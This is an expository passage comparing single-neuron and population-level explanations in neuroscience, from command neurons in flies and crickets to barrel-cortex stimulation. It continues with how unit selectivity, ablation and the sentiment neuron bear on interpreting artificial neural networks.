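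Patterns also develop over time, and a perturbation can test how. In 2024 Amit Vinograd and colleagues studied neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice whose activity rises during aggressive encounters and then persists. Earlier modelling had suggested an approximate line attractor. This is a line in activity space along which activity stays where it is put, while activity pushed off the line returns to it. In the simplest version, with x as the position along the line and z as the distance from it,

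x(next) = x + input

z(next) = 0.5 × z + input

A pulse of 1 moves x to 1, and x stays there until a second pulse moves it to 2. A pulse of 1 also moves z to 1, but z then falls to 0.5 and then to 0.25. A system like x could store how aggressive the mouse has become.

Vinograd's team found similar dynamics in mice that were held still while watching other mice fight, a setup that allowed the researchers to film and stimulate individual cells. When they stimulated cells that contributed to the line, the effects of successive pulses added up and persisted. Activity that they pushed off the line quickly returned to it. Recording alone could not have shown this, since a steady input can also make activity persist. The results support the proposed dynamics, but they concern the effect of stimulation on other neural activity, so they don't show that moving along the line makes a mouse attack.

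### Readouts that the experimenter sets

Brain-computer interfaces offer another way to find out which patterns matter. A computer records a few dozen neurons and converts their activity into cursor movement by a rule the experimenter chose. The experimenter therefore knows the potent and null directions exactly, at least for the cursor, and doesn't have to estimate them from correlations.

*Constraints on neural redundancy* used this to study how the brain chooses among patterns that move the cursor identically. In the two-cell example, the changes (1, 1) and (5, −3) both give an output of 2. The recordings showed that activity in the null directions was coupled to activity in the potent ones, so particular cursor movements tended to go with particular null patterns, at least during the first few hundred trials after the experimenters changed the rule. This did not fit the hypothesis that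 the brain lets the null part vary freely, or the hypothesis that it keeps firing as low as possible to save energy.

Because of this coupling, an observer could decode something about the cursor's movement from directions of neural activity that, by construction, have no direct effect on it. In an ordinary experiment, where the readout is unknown, those directions would appear to contribute to the movement. They may still affect the activity that comes next, as preparatory activity does, but they are not needed to specify the cursor's movement at that moment.

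Other interface experiments have changed the rule to test which patterns an animal can produce. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues first measured the subspace that held most of a monkey's usual activity. They then switched to rules that required the monkey either to use patterns within that subspace in a new way or to produce patterns outside it. The monkeys usually learned the first kind of rule within a session but had much more trouble with the second. This is good evidence that the subspace reflects a real constraint on the neurons, since an arbitrary statistical summary would not predict what the monkeys could learn. The constraint isn't permanent, however, since Emily Oby and colleagues reported in 2019 that monkeys could produce new patterns after several days of training.

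A circuit may produce some patterns of activity more easily than others, but this does not show that the easier patterns contribute to behaviour. In the two-cell example, the null direction holds 99% of the variance, so an animal might find it very easy to change activity along that direction, but the change would have no effect on the output.

### Fitting a small circuit inside a large one

PCA and reduced-rank regression describe patterns without describing how one pattern affects another. Christopher Langdon and Tatiana Engel's latent circuit model, published in 2025, tries to do both. It assumes that a few hidden nodes interact and that each recorded unit reflects a mixture of them:

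y = Qx

dx/dt = −x + f(wx + input)

Here y is the activity of the recorded units and x is the activity of the nodes. Each column of Q is one node's pattern of joint activity. The matrix w holds the connections between nodes, and f replaces negative values with zero. The choice is a weighted sum of the nodes' activity. Fitting the model to both the recordings and the choices gives a wiring diagram of the connections between patterns.

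The diagram makes predictions about the connections in the large network. To strengthen the connection from node j to node i by a small amount ε, an experimenter changes the connection from every unit b to every unit a by

ΔW_ab = ε × Q_ai × Q_bj

This spreads the intervention across many connections, each altered by a different amount. Silencing units one at a time would never produce it.

Langdon and Engel applied the method to recurrent networks trained to judge one of two properties of a stimulus. A cue indicated which one to judge. In the small fitted circuit, the nodes for the cue inhibited those for the irrelevant property. When Langdon and Engel altered the large network's connections in the corresponding patterns, its choices changed as expected from the small circuit. Dubreuil's networks also reduced the response to the irrelevant property, but with separate groups of units. In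 Langdon and Engel's networks, the same computation occurred between overlapping patterns, so looking for clusters of units could have missed it.

They also found suppression of the irrelevant property in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a similar task. Valerio Mante and colleagues had concluded in 2013, from an analysis based on correlations, that irrelevant signals reached this area without being filtered out. Both findings might be partly correct, because a signal can be easy to decode along one direction but suppressed along the direction that drives the choice. The evidence from monkeys is weaker than the evidence from the artificial networks, because nobody can yet alter a monkey's connections in a chosen pattern, and a different circuit might fit the same recordings.

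### What a count of dimensions means

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the number of dimensions in a recording. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, notes that many studies reduce the number of dimensions in their recordings, but few systematically examine how many there are. He distinguishes two views of the method. On the weak view, reducing the dimensions is a convenient way to summarise data. On the strong view, the brain itself operates with a few underlying signals, and each neuron is a noisy, replaceable part of the machinery that carries them. A neuron that fires before a left turn would then have no meaning of its own but would contribute heavily to the joint pattern that means "left".

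Researchers can interpret the same measurement as evidence that neural activity is high-dimensional or low-dimensional. Carsen Stringer's recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex had 128 dimensions of reliably shared activity, which accounted for about 86% of the population's variance. Her team considered 128 dimensions high, but Humphries notes that this is about 1% of the possible number, so another reader could call it low.

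The number of dimensions also depends on the experiment. An animal doing one simple task may use only a few of the patterns available to it, and most anaesthetics make neurons fire together, which lowers the number further. Measuring activity in longer time steps also lowers it. If five cells fire one after another within a second, counts taken every 10 milliseconds show five separate events, but counts taken every second show five cells active together. In recordings from a sea slug's motor system, Humphries found that the number of dimensions fell as he lengthened the step.

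Curved patterns cause a different difficulty. Suppose two cells track the direction θ in which an animal is facing:

r₁ = 10 + 5 cos θ

r₂ = 10 + 5 sin θ

As the animal turns, the activity traces a circle. PCA finds two equal components, but a single number, θ, specifies every point, so the activity has an embedding dimension of two and an intrinsic dimension of one. With many cells, each active only for a narrow range of directions, the circle curves through far more dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is still one. Humphries therefore treats the number of dimensions found by a linear method such as PCA as an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension, so a high number is not evidence against the strong view.

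Perich (2026) argues in *Dimensionality* that many apparent disagreements about dimensionality arise because researchers are measuring different things. He gives the example of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as a rat explores. Experimenters recorded more than 100 of these cells. PCA showed that their activity lay mostly within about six dimensions, and a nonlinear method revealed a two-dimensional surface shaped like a doughnut. All three numbers are correct. Perich worries that arguments over whether activity is high or low dimensional distract from the processes that produce it.

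His distinction resolves much of the dispute about numbers but leaves open Humphries's question of whether the brain uses the reduced signals. The reduction may also discard more than noise. Humphries cites modelling work suggesting that neurons whose activity is nearly independent of their neighbours' may give the most consistent responses in the visual cortex, and keeping only shared patterns would remove these neurons.

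The embedding can affect behaviour even when the intrinsic dimension stays the same. The extra cell that fired only to red circles added no information about the objects, but it allowed a downstream neuron to solve the exclusive-or problem. This gain shows up in the shattering dimensionality but not in the number of intrinsic dimensions.

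## The case for starting from single cells

Some researchers who study patterns of joint activity treat individual neurons as interchangeable parts. Many physiologists object that a pattern can't do anything by itself. Neurons influence one another mostly at synapses, the junctions between them, so whatever a pattern does, it does through particular cells and their connections. (Neurons also affect one another through diffusing chemicals and weak electric fields, but these come from cells too.)

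In the earlier example with two cells and one output, the direction (+1, +1) was potent because both cells excited the output. If the second cell inhibited it instead, the output would be r₁ − r₂, so (+1, +1) would become null and (+1, −1) potent. The two cells could fire exactly as before, so we would need to know their connections to tell which pattern affected the output.

This argument doesn't show that studying cells one at a time is a good way to understand a brain, since each cell's effect might be tiny and depend on thousands of other cells. Physiologists who start from single cells therefore also claim that some cells have large, specific effects, and that a population description without cells leaves out how the cells carry out the computation. Experiments can test the claim about effects, but the claim about computation depends partly on what counts as an explanation.

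### Neurons that seem to command a behaviour

The most striking evidence comes from invertebrates. Cornelis Wiersma found that making a single giant nerve fibre fire in a crayfish could produce a meaningful piece of behaviour, and physiologists began to speak of command neurons. By the 1970s many of them used the term for any neuron that evoked a behaviour when stimulated. Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, objected that this ignored what the neuron does in normal life. They proposed to reserve the term for a neuron that is both necessary and sufficient to initiate a behaviour, and gave three tests:

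1. Record the neuron while the animal receives a stimulus and responds, to establish its normal firing pattern.
2. Remove the neuron, and check that the stimulus no longer elicits the response.
3. Make the neuron fire in its normal pattern, and check that the complete response occurs.

The third test is stricter than most stimulation experiments, because a neuron driven much faster than usual may activate cells it normally would not.

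Kupfermann and Weiss also defined a command system as a group of neurons that pass the tests only when taken together. A member that elicits part of the behaviour by itself is a command element, and one that elicits no behaviour by itself but alters what the others produce is a modulatory element.

*The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990) gives a first-hand account of work on a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* that looked like an ideal command neuron. It connected to many other neurons and even sent axons to muscles, yet stimulating it never evoked a behaviour. It was a modulatory cell, with little or no effect unless other neurons were also active. Its extensive connections had suggested the wrong role, as a neuron's tuning also can.

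A neuron that controls singing in crickets comes much closer to meeting the criteria. Male crickets sing by rubbing their wings together. Two neurons descend from the brain to the circuits in the body that generate the song's rhythm, and their steady firing keeps those circuits active. In one species of field cricket, injecting current into one of these neurons can start the song, and blocking its spikes stops the song, even if it began spontaneously. The University of Cambridge's *Neural Control of Singing Behaviour* describes these command neurons as sufficient and necessary for the control of singing.

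The evidence does not fully meet the second test, which is whether singing can begin without the neuron. Stopping a song in progress shows only that the neuron sustains singing. The title of Berthold Hedwig's 2000 paper on the neuron also states that the neuron's efficacy depends on the cricket's behavioural state, so the same firing does not always have the same result. The neuron's firing contains little information about how the cricket sings, because it is steady and the rhythm comes from other cells.

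In other animals, context changes the behaviour itself. Mullins and Friesen (2012) describe a leech neuron that starts swimming when the animal is submerged and crawling when the water is shallow. They also describe a cricket neuron that makes the animal turn away during flight but produces no movement on the ground. The leech neuron can help cause both behaviours, but something else has to determine which one occurs.

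The worm *C. elegans* is a harder case for the single-cell approach, because it has only 302 neurons and researchers know almost all the connections between them, which together are called the connectome. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*, published in 2024, reports that four types of neuron, called command interneurons, supply 62% of the chemical input to the motor neurons along the worm's body. Despite this large share, *Synaptic polarity of the interneuron circuit controlling C. elegans locomotion* reports that destroying interneurons in this circuit, singly or in combination, never completely abolished the worm's movement. It concludes that the behaviour depends largely on collective activity, with some neurons more dominant than others. Recordings across the worm's brain also show that the command interneurons belong to a much more widely dispersed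 network.

The idea of a single command neuron is still in use despite these difficulties. Fly larvae glue themselves to a surface before metamorphosis, and in *Triggering and modulation of a complex behavior*, Fernandez-Acosta, Zanini and colleagues (2025) attribute this behaviour to one such neuron.

### Commands that work by recruiting other neurons

Adult fruit flies let researchers see how a command neuron affects the neurons around it. About 1,300 descending neurons connect the fly's brain to its nerve cord, which contains the circuits for moving the legs and wings. Stimulating as few as two of them can make the fly walk, groom or lay eggs. Yet recordings show that many are active at once during walking. Physiologists had therefore proposed two accounts of how the brain controls the body, one in which a few neurons send a simple command and another in which a large population specifies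 the movement in detail.

Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024), in *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, tested whether both could be true. They used light to stimulate three sets of descending neurons, which trigger forward walking, antennal grooming and backward walking respectively, while filming the axons of other descending neurons in the neck. All three sets activated additional neurons, most strongly for forward walking and most weakly for backward walking. The samples were small, with only three flies in the grooming experiment.

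Since stimulation can produce unnatural firing, Braun and colleagues compared neural activity during stimulation with activity during natural behaviour in the same flies. For backward walking, the two were largely similar. For forward walking, stimulation also strongly activated a small group of neurons that stayed silent when the fly walked on its own. Most of the recruited neurons had similar activity in both cases, but the experiment didn't fully satisfy Kupfermann and Weiss's requirement of a normal firing pattern.

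The fly connectome suggested an explanation for the differences between the behaviours. The neurons for forward walking connect directly to 32 other descending neurons, those for grooming to 23 and those for backward walking to 14. If the behaviours depend heavily on these recruited neurons, losing them should impair forward walking most and backward walking least.

Braun and colleagues tested this by removing the flies' heads. A headless fly can survive for hours, and light can still activate the severed axons of the command-like neurons in the nerve cord. But these neurons can no longer recruit other descending neurons, because those connections are in the brain. When stimulated, headless flies could still walk backwards, but they could not produce complete forward walking or grooming. Neurons that normally recruit many partners produced only simple, stereotyped movements on their own,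 which makes them more like command elements than command neurons.

Removing the head is a drastic intervention, since it also removes every other signal from the brain. General weakness can't explain why backward walking survived and the other two behaviours did not, though backward walking might need less input from the brain. Three behaviours are too few to establish a relation with the number of partners, so Braun and colleagues tested it with nine further sets of command-like neurons, and the results supported their account. They had also tried a gentler method, inhibiting part of the descending population with light, but this made the flies groom.

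These results partly support both sides. A population of neurons produces forward walking, so describing only the two neurons that start it would miss most of the mechanism. But those two are not interchangeable with the others, and their connections helped to predict which behaviours would need a population. A summary of the joint activity alone would not have allowed that prediction.

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the connectome to simulate the whole fly brain, with each model neuron adding up its inputs and firing by a simple rule. They built the model from the neurons' connections and the transmitters they probably use, without recordings of their activity. The model predicted which neurons in the brain's feeding region would, when activated, make motor neurons fire, and experiments in living flies supported these predictions. These results are good evidence that cell-by-cell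 wiring can be enough to predict a neuron's effect, at least for a short path from taste to movement.

Connectomes leave out facts that can reverse a prediction. Glutamate can excite or inhibit a fly neuron depending on the receptors that receive it, so a map may show a strong connection without showing whether it excites or inhibits. The leech neuron triggers swimming or crawling depending on the water level, but its connections presumably don't change when the level drops, so a model that predicts its effect must also include the state of the other neurons.

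### Fourteen spikes in one cortical cell

A rat's cortex contains millions of neurons, and no one expects any of them to be a command neuron for touch. *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* (Knauer and Stüttgen, 2019) quotes a common view that in such large brains, "as in any good democracy, individual neurons count for little".

Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht tested this directly in 2008 in the barrel cortex, the part of the rat's touch area that receives signals from the whiskers. They first trained rats to lick in response to weak electrical stimulation of this area, which activates an unknown number of cells. They then placed a fine glass pipette against one neuron and passed a current that made only that cell fire, typically about 14 times. The rats licked on about 5% more trials than without stimulation.

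Suppose that a rat licks on 20% of trials without stimulation and 25% of trials with it. To show that this difference is twice its standard error, an experimenter would need about 550 trials of each kind:

standard error = √(0.2 × 0.8/550 + 0.25 × 0.75/550) ≈ 0.025

It is hard to keep a pipette beside one cell for that long while an animal performs a task, so the researchers pooled results across cells. The average effect is convincing, but the size of any one cell's effect is much less certain.

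Stimulating cells that were probably excitatory had a weak effect on average, while stimulating probable inhibitory cells had stronger and more variable effects. In *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, Borst and Houweling (2018) found that an excitatory cell's impact was related to how it responded to whisker movement. Their results suggest that the rat's readout gives disproportionate weight to inhibitory cells and to strongly responding cells in the deep layers. If so, a cell's tuning was a useful clue to its relevance here, unlike in many of the earlier examples.

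The experiment does not show that rats normally rely on single cells to feel things. They had been trained to detect artificial activity in that part of the cortex, and they missed the stimulation of a single cell far more often than they detected it. Mice, by comparison, can reliably report the activation of about 60 cells at once after similar training.

A single cell in the cortex also acts through other cells. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* describes an experiment by Alex Kwan and Yang Dan in the mouse visual cortex. Stimulating one cell activated only 20 of the 1,152 excitatory cells measured, but 5 of 17 inhibitory cells of one type. Knauer and Stüttgen stimulated 17 cells, one at a time, in two anaesthetised rats and recorded 630 nearby units. Firing rates changed significantly in 50 of these units, compared with about 32 expected by chance. The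 average rate fell slightly, so a burst from one cell may tend to reduce its neighbours' firing.

Later experiments varied the current injected into the cell. Stimulating for longer did not make the rats respond more often, and a stronger current made little difference, but an irregular current made them respond much more. Bernardi, Doron and colleagues (2021), in *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, used these findings to compare ways in which the rest of the brain might read out the cortex. If A(t) is the combined activity of many cells, one possibility is a readout that responds to A itself, smoothed over time. Another responds to how much A has changed in the last 10 milliseconds:

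D(t) = A(t) − A(t − 10 ms)

If stimulating a cell changes A by a constant amount for 200 milliseconds, D differs from zero for only 10 milliseconds after the start and 10 milliseconds after the end. Extending the stimulation to 400 milliseconds does not increase that time. An irregular current keeps changing A, so the readout has many more chances to detect the stimulation. In the simulations, a network that approximated this second readout reproduced the main features of the rats' behaviour. The first readout did not, even when the model's neurons and synapses responded less to steady input.

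Here the bottom-up approach produced evidence about a population. Bernardi and colleagues needed a model of thousands of neurons to explain the result, but the experimenters could narrow the possible readouts only because they knew exactly which cell they had stimulated and how. A different readout could still produce the same behaviour.

Single cells have clearer effects closer to the muscles. Brecht and colleagues found that stimulating one cell in a rat's motor cortex could produce small, rhythmic whisker movements, whose size and timing depended on the number and frequency of the spikes. Cells in the facial nucleus connect directly to the whisker muscles. *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* reports that each of their spikes causes a brief twitch after a fixed delay, while the effect of a spike in the motor cortex depends on the spikes around it.

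### The population doctrine and two kinds of explanation

The opposing position is the population doctrine, which Ebitz and Hayden define as the belief that the population, rather than the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation. They credit the term to a 2019 paper by Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham. A researcher who follows the doctrine treats the recorded cells as a partial view of the whole population's activity, not as a sample of separate units. Recording thousands of cells is neither necessary nor sufficient for this approach.

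The doctrine's best support comes from questions that are hard to answer with one cell. Marlene Cohen and John Maunsell, for example, studied how attention varied from moment to moment in monkeys watching for a subtle visual change. One neuron's firing is too noisy to show this on a single trial, so they found the direction in activity space that best distinguished attention to one place from attention to another. The population's position along that direction on each trial predicted whether the monkey would notice the change.

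Both sides agree that cells produce the activity and that they work together. Vaccari and colleagues accept that groups of neurons are the brain's functional units, but describe single neurons as the components that compute. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an explanation should contain. David Barack and John Krakauer (2021) call the two options Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian, after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, and John Hopfield, who modelled memories as stable patterns in a network. A Sherringtonian explanation describes how specific neurons and connections process signals, while a Hopfieldian one describes how a population's activity moves through a space of possible states. Barack and Krakauer argue that cognition should be explained primarily in Hopfieldian terms, with the details of particular cells secondary.

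The line attractor found in aggressive mice shows how the two differ. In the simple version, activity along the line persists and activity off it halves at each step. Two cells can produce this behaviour:

r₁(next) = 0.75 × r₁ + 0.25 × r₂

r₂(next) = 0.25 × r₁ + 0.75 × r₂

Adding the equations shows that r₁ + r₂ stays the same, and subtracting them shows that r₁ − r₂ halves. A Hopfieldian explanation of the memory is that the circuit preserves the sum. This explanation is informative because it applies to any circuit with that property, however many cells it has.

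The equations do not show where the 0.75 comes from. A slow current inside each cell could keep most of its activity going, or each cell could excite neighbours that excite it back. If an experimenter blocks all the synapses, cells with slow currents lose only the 0.25 terms, and the sum falls by a quarter at each step. Cells that depend on their neighbours lose all their activity at the next step. The two circuits behave identically until the synapses are blocked, so the population description can't predict what blocking them will do. A physiologist would say that the description leaves out the mechanism of the memory, though a population theorist could reply that it still correctly identifies what the memory is.

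Ebitz and Hayden partly agree with the physiologist. They note that finding activity that represents a movement's velocity doesn't explain how the brain generates a fast movement.

Parker, who used small circuits to show how silencing and stimulation can mislead, thinks that neither kind of explanation is enough. He says that to explain behaviour at the cellular level, researchers would have to identify the neurons involved, establish their direct connections, measure the properties of the cells and synapses, and show how all of these together generate the behaviour. He argues that after decades of work they have not managed this even in simple nervous systems. They often fill the gaps with assumptions, or use the average for a cell type and ignore the variation among real cells. He also rejects Francis Crick's statement that higher-level approaches are "suspect until confirmed at the molecular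 level".

But Parker does not conclude that researchers should ignore cells and study only computations or representations. He sees the unsolved problem as how neurons that communicate one to one produce effects across whole populations and over different lengths of time. The fly experiment solves a small part of this problem because it traces the signal from two neurons to the others they recruit and then to the behaviour.

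Parker cites an estimate that working out every connection in a system of 1,000 fully interacting components would take 2,000 years, though he considers it unrealistic to assume that every component interacts with every other. Connectomes have since made mapping the connections much less of an obstacle, at least in flies. Measuring the properties of every cell and synapse remains a much larger task, and those properties distinguish the two explanations of the line attractor.

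### Which disagreements experiments can settle

Experiments can test whether cells are interchangeable and whether a behaviour depends on any one of them. The evidence is against cells being completely interchangeable. Two particular neurons can start a fly walking, and some cell types in the rat's barrel cortex influence detection much more than others. But a behaviour may not depend on any one cell, even in a nervous system as small as the worm's. Experiments can't settle whether preserving the sum of two firing rates explains a memory or only describes it, but they can show which description predicts the effect of a given intervention. A researcher choosing between a drug that blocks synapses and one that blocks a current inside cells will need the cellular description.

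One advantage of a small nervous system is that single-cell experiments are easier to repeat across animals. *Descending control of motor sequences in Drosophila* notes that signals from about 130,000 neurons in the fly's brain pass through only 1,300 descending neurons, and that many types of descending neuron consist of a single pair. Experimenters can find the same pair in every fly and repeat an experiment on it. By comparison, about 70,000 neurons connect a mouse's cortex to its spinal cord, and the equivalent human pathway has more than a million. An experimenter can't return to the same cortical cell in the next rat, so even single-cell experiments in the cortex produce conclusions about cell types.

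A cell's position in the circuit may matter more than the size of the brain. A rat has vastly more neurons than the worm, yet one spike in its facial nucleus moves a whisker, while the worm can still move after losing its command interneurons. Starting from single cells is most promising near the muscles, at bottlenecks such as the fly's neck, and for behaviours such as song or escape that vary little each time. It is less promising for flexible judgements in the cortex, where the relevant signals are spread over many cells and the same cells serve several tasks. There, analysing joint activity is usually the better way to find out what needs explaining, and experiments on identified cell types can then test how the circuit produces it.

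## Selectivity and decoding in artificial networks

Experimenters can seldom measure a cell's tuning and its importance in the same brain, and in area 8A the two were measured in different monkeys. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit, remove one without changing its neighbours, test the network on the same pictures and then put the unit back. The other connections stay fixed unless the researcher retrains them, so the network can't learn to compensate before the test, although redundant units may already make up for the loss. The researcher can also train a new network under a rule that changes how its units respond.

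### The class selectivity index

Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the tuning index that physiologists use for neurons:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for the rest scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.8. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

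The index measures how exclusively a unit responds to one class, which differs from how much information the unit carries about the class. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. A unit whose activation is 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else has a selectivity of 1 and carries 0.47 bits. A unit whose activation is 1 for five classes and 0 for the other five has a selectivity of only 0.38 but carries 1 bit. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, and the results were similar.

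### The dispute over removing units

Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind studied three networks. One classified handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), another sorted small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and the largest sorted photographs into 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They removed each unit by holding its activation at 0, then compared the damage with the unit's selectivity.

A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage its removal caused. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, where 1 would mean complete agreement. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them might mislead researchers about how networks work. They noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for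 features such as edges or textures.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure of damage. They examined a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

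Overall accuracy hides such losses because it is an average over classes. If removing a unit lowered accuracy by 23 points on one of 365 classes and did not affect the others, overall accuracy would fall by 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity did not predict a large overall loss, but found that it did predict the largest loss on any single class.

The largest of 365 losses will be high partly by chance, so this measure needs a control. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions in activity space, each a mixture of many units. Removing units did more damage to particular classes than removing these directions did. But the units' selectivity did not reliably identify the class that would suffer most. A model that used selectivity to predict this class was right about 38% of the time, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

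Redundancy could have hidden some units' importance in both studies. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore ranked units by how informative or selective they were, then removed more and more of them from the top or the bottom of the ranking. In one layer with 500 units, about 100 of the most informative units were enough for full performance, but abolishing performance required removing about 250.

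When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a digit network together, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing units at random. This seemed to support Morcos and colleagues. But when they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative units usually did the most harm. Invented numbers show how both results can hold:

| | Information about the class | Accuracy lost on removal |
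|---|---|---|
| Unit A, first layer | 0.1 bits | 6 points |
| Unit B, first layer | 0.2 bits | 8 points |
| Unit C, second layer | 0.6 bits | 1 point |
| Unit D, second layer | 0.7 bits | 3 points |

Within each layer, more informative units matter more, but the relation reverses across the whole network, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happens because the first layer extracts general features that are individually uninformative but that all later processing depends on, while many second-layer units duplicate one another.

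The paradox explains only part of the conflict. Morcos and colleagues had also analysed layers separately in the two networks that classified photographs. The negative correlation between selectivity and importance in the CIFAR-10 network came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relation. Some of the remaining difference may come from training. Those networks used batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity during training, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak link between selectivity and importance in networks trained that way. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalization reduced the damage to particular classes from removing one unit. A selective unit's importance therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as its tuning.

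How units are removed affects the results. Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average activation did more damage than holding them at 0, while Amjad and colleagues found a few cases in which it did slightly less.

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) raises the question of what predicts a unit's importance if selectivity doesn't. One answer is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which Zhou and colleagues found predicted both the overall loss and the largest loss on one class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicates its importance. Physiologists can't easily measure the equivalent in a brain, and the sum doesn't describe what the unit does.

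### Training networks to be less selective

Removing units from a finished network can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing the training. A classifier normally learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures its errors. They added a second term:

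loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. The average excludes the output layer, because its units have to be selective for the network to classify its input.

ResNet18, a standard image classifier, reached 51.57% accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet with ordinary training. With a moderate penalty on selectivity, its average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and its accuracy rose to 53.60%. With a stronger penalty, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to about its original level. In ResNet20, a related network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity 2.5-fold without losing accuracy, and about 20-fold with a loss of roughly 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward lowered accuracy, and the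 largest reduced it to about 25%.

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving the selectivity into combinations of units, since a weighted sum of mixed units can recover a pure signal. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective weighted sums of units. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the best weighted sums stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty. Those layers are close to the output, which has to separate the classes.

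The experiment shows that an image classifier can do well without very selective units, but a network trained in the ordinary way may still use the selective units it has. The network that classified places might have worked without a bed unit if its training had penalised one, but once trained, it lost 15 points on bedrooms when that unit was removed.

The penalty also applied only to selectivity for classes. A unit can respond very selectively to a feature without being selective for a class; "bed", for example, was not one of the 365 classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units tuned to the orientation of edges did more harm than removing untuned ones. They also limit their conclusion to image classifiers.

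### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described the best-known selective unit in a language network, which they found without looking for it. They trained a network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text (roughly, the next character), without labels showing which reviews were favourable. One unit took clearly different values after positive and negative reviews. A threshold on that unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this one unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the network had kept.

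That conclusion doesn't follow, because the other units might carry the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, took the published network and trained new classifiers with and without the unit:

| Units available to the classifier | Accuracy on single sentences from film reviews | Accuracy on full IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 92.28% |
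| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 91.46% |

The sentiment unit was highly informative alone but added almost nothing to the other units. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets produced a more accurate classifier than the sentiment unit did.

Their result concerns what an outside observer can decode. They removed the unit from a classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier, but left the unit in the language network while it predicted text. The network might still have relied on the unit, even though the retrained classifier could find the same information in other units.

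Radford and colleagues had better evidence on this point because they intervened on the network. When they fixed the unit at one extreme, the network wrote mostly favourable reviews, and at the other extreme it wrote mostly unfavourable ones, so the unit can influence the text. But holding it at an extreme value for every character is strong stimulation and may exaggerate its normal role. A complementary test would hold the unit at a neutral value, give the network the start of an enthusiastic review and see whether the continuation stayed enthusiastic.

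"Sentiment" may also be too broad a description of what the network kept. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The activity used by the classifier, taken at the end of a text, therefore reflected the last few words much more than the reviewer's overall verdict.

Later work has shifted attention from single units to directions in activity space. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in a range of language models, one direction captures most of the distinction between positive and negative text. Intervening on that direction changed the models' behaviour, and the mechanism involved a small subset of neurons and attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another). Research on single units has also continued. In 2025 Tak and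 colleagues, and separately Lee and colleagues, identified emotion-sensitive units in large language models and examined their causal relevance. These studies intervene on the network as well as measuring selectivity.

### When the strongest examples mislead

Measuring a unit's selectivity for a class requires labelled examples. Without labels, researchers often find the inputs that activate the unit most and look for what those inputs have in common. Hubel and Wiesel did something similar when they searched for the slit of light that made a cell fire fastest.

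In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on a Google language model that produces 768 activations for each sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top examples from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels were about characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. Anyone who used only one of these sources would have described the unit clearly and confidently, but the description would have failed on the other two.

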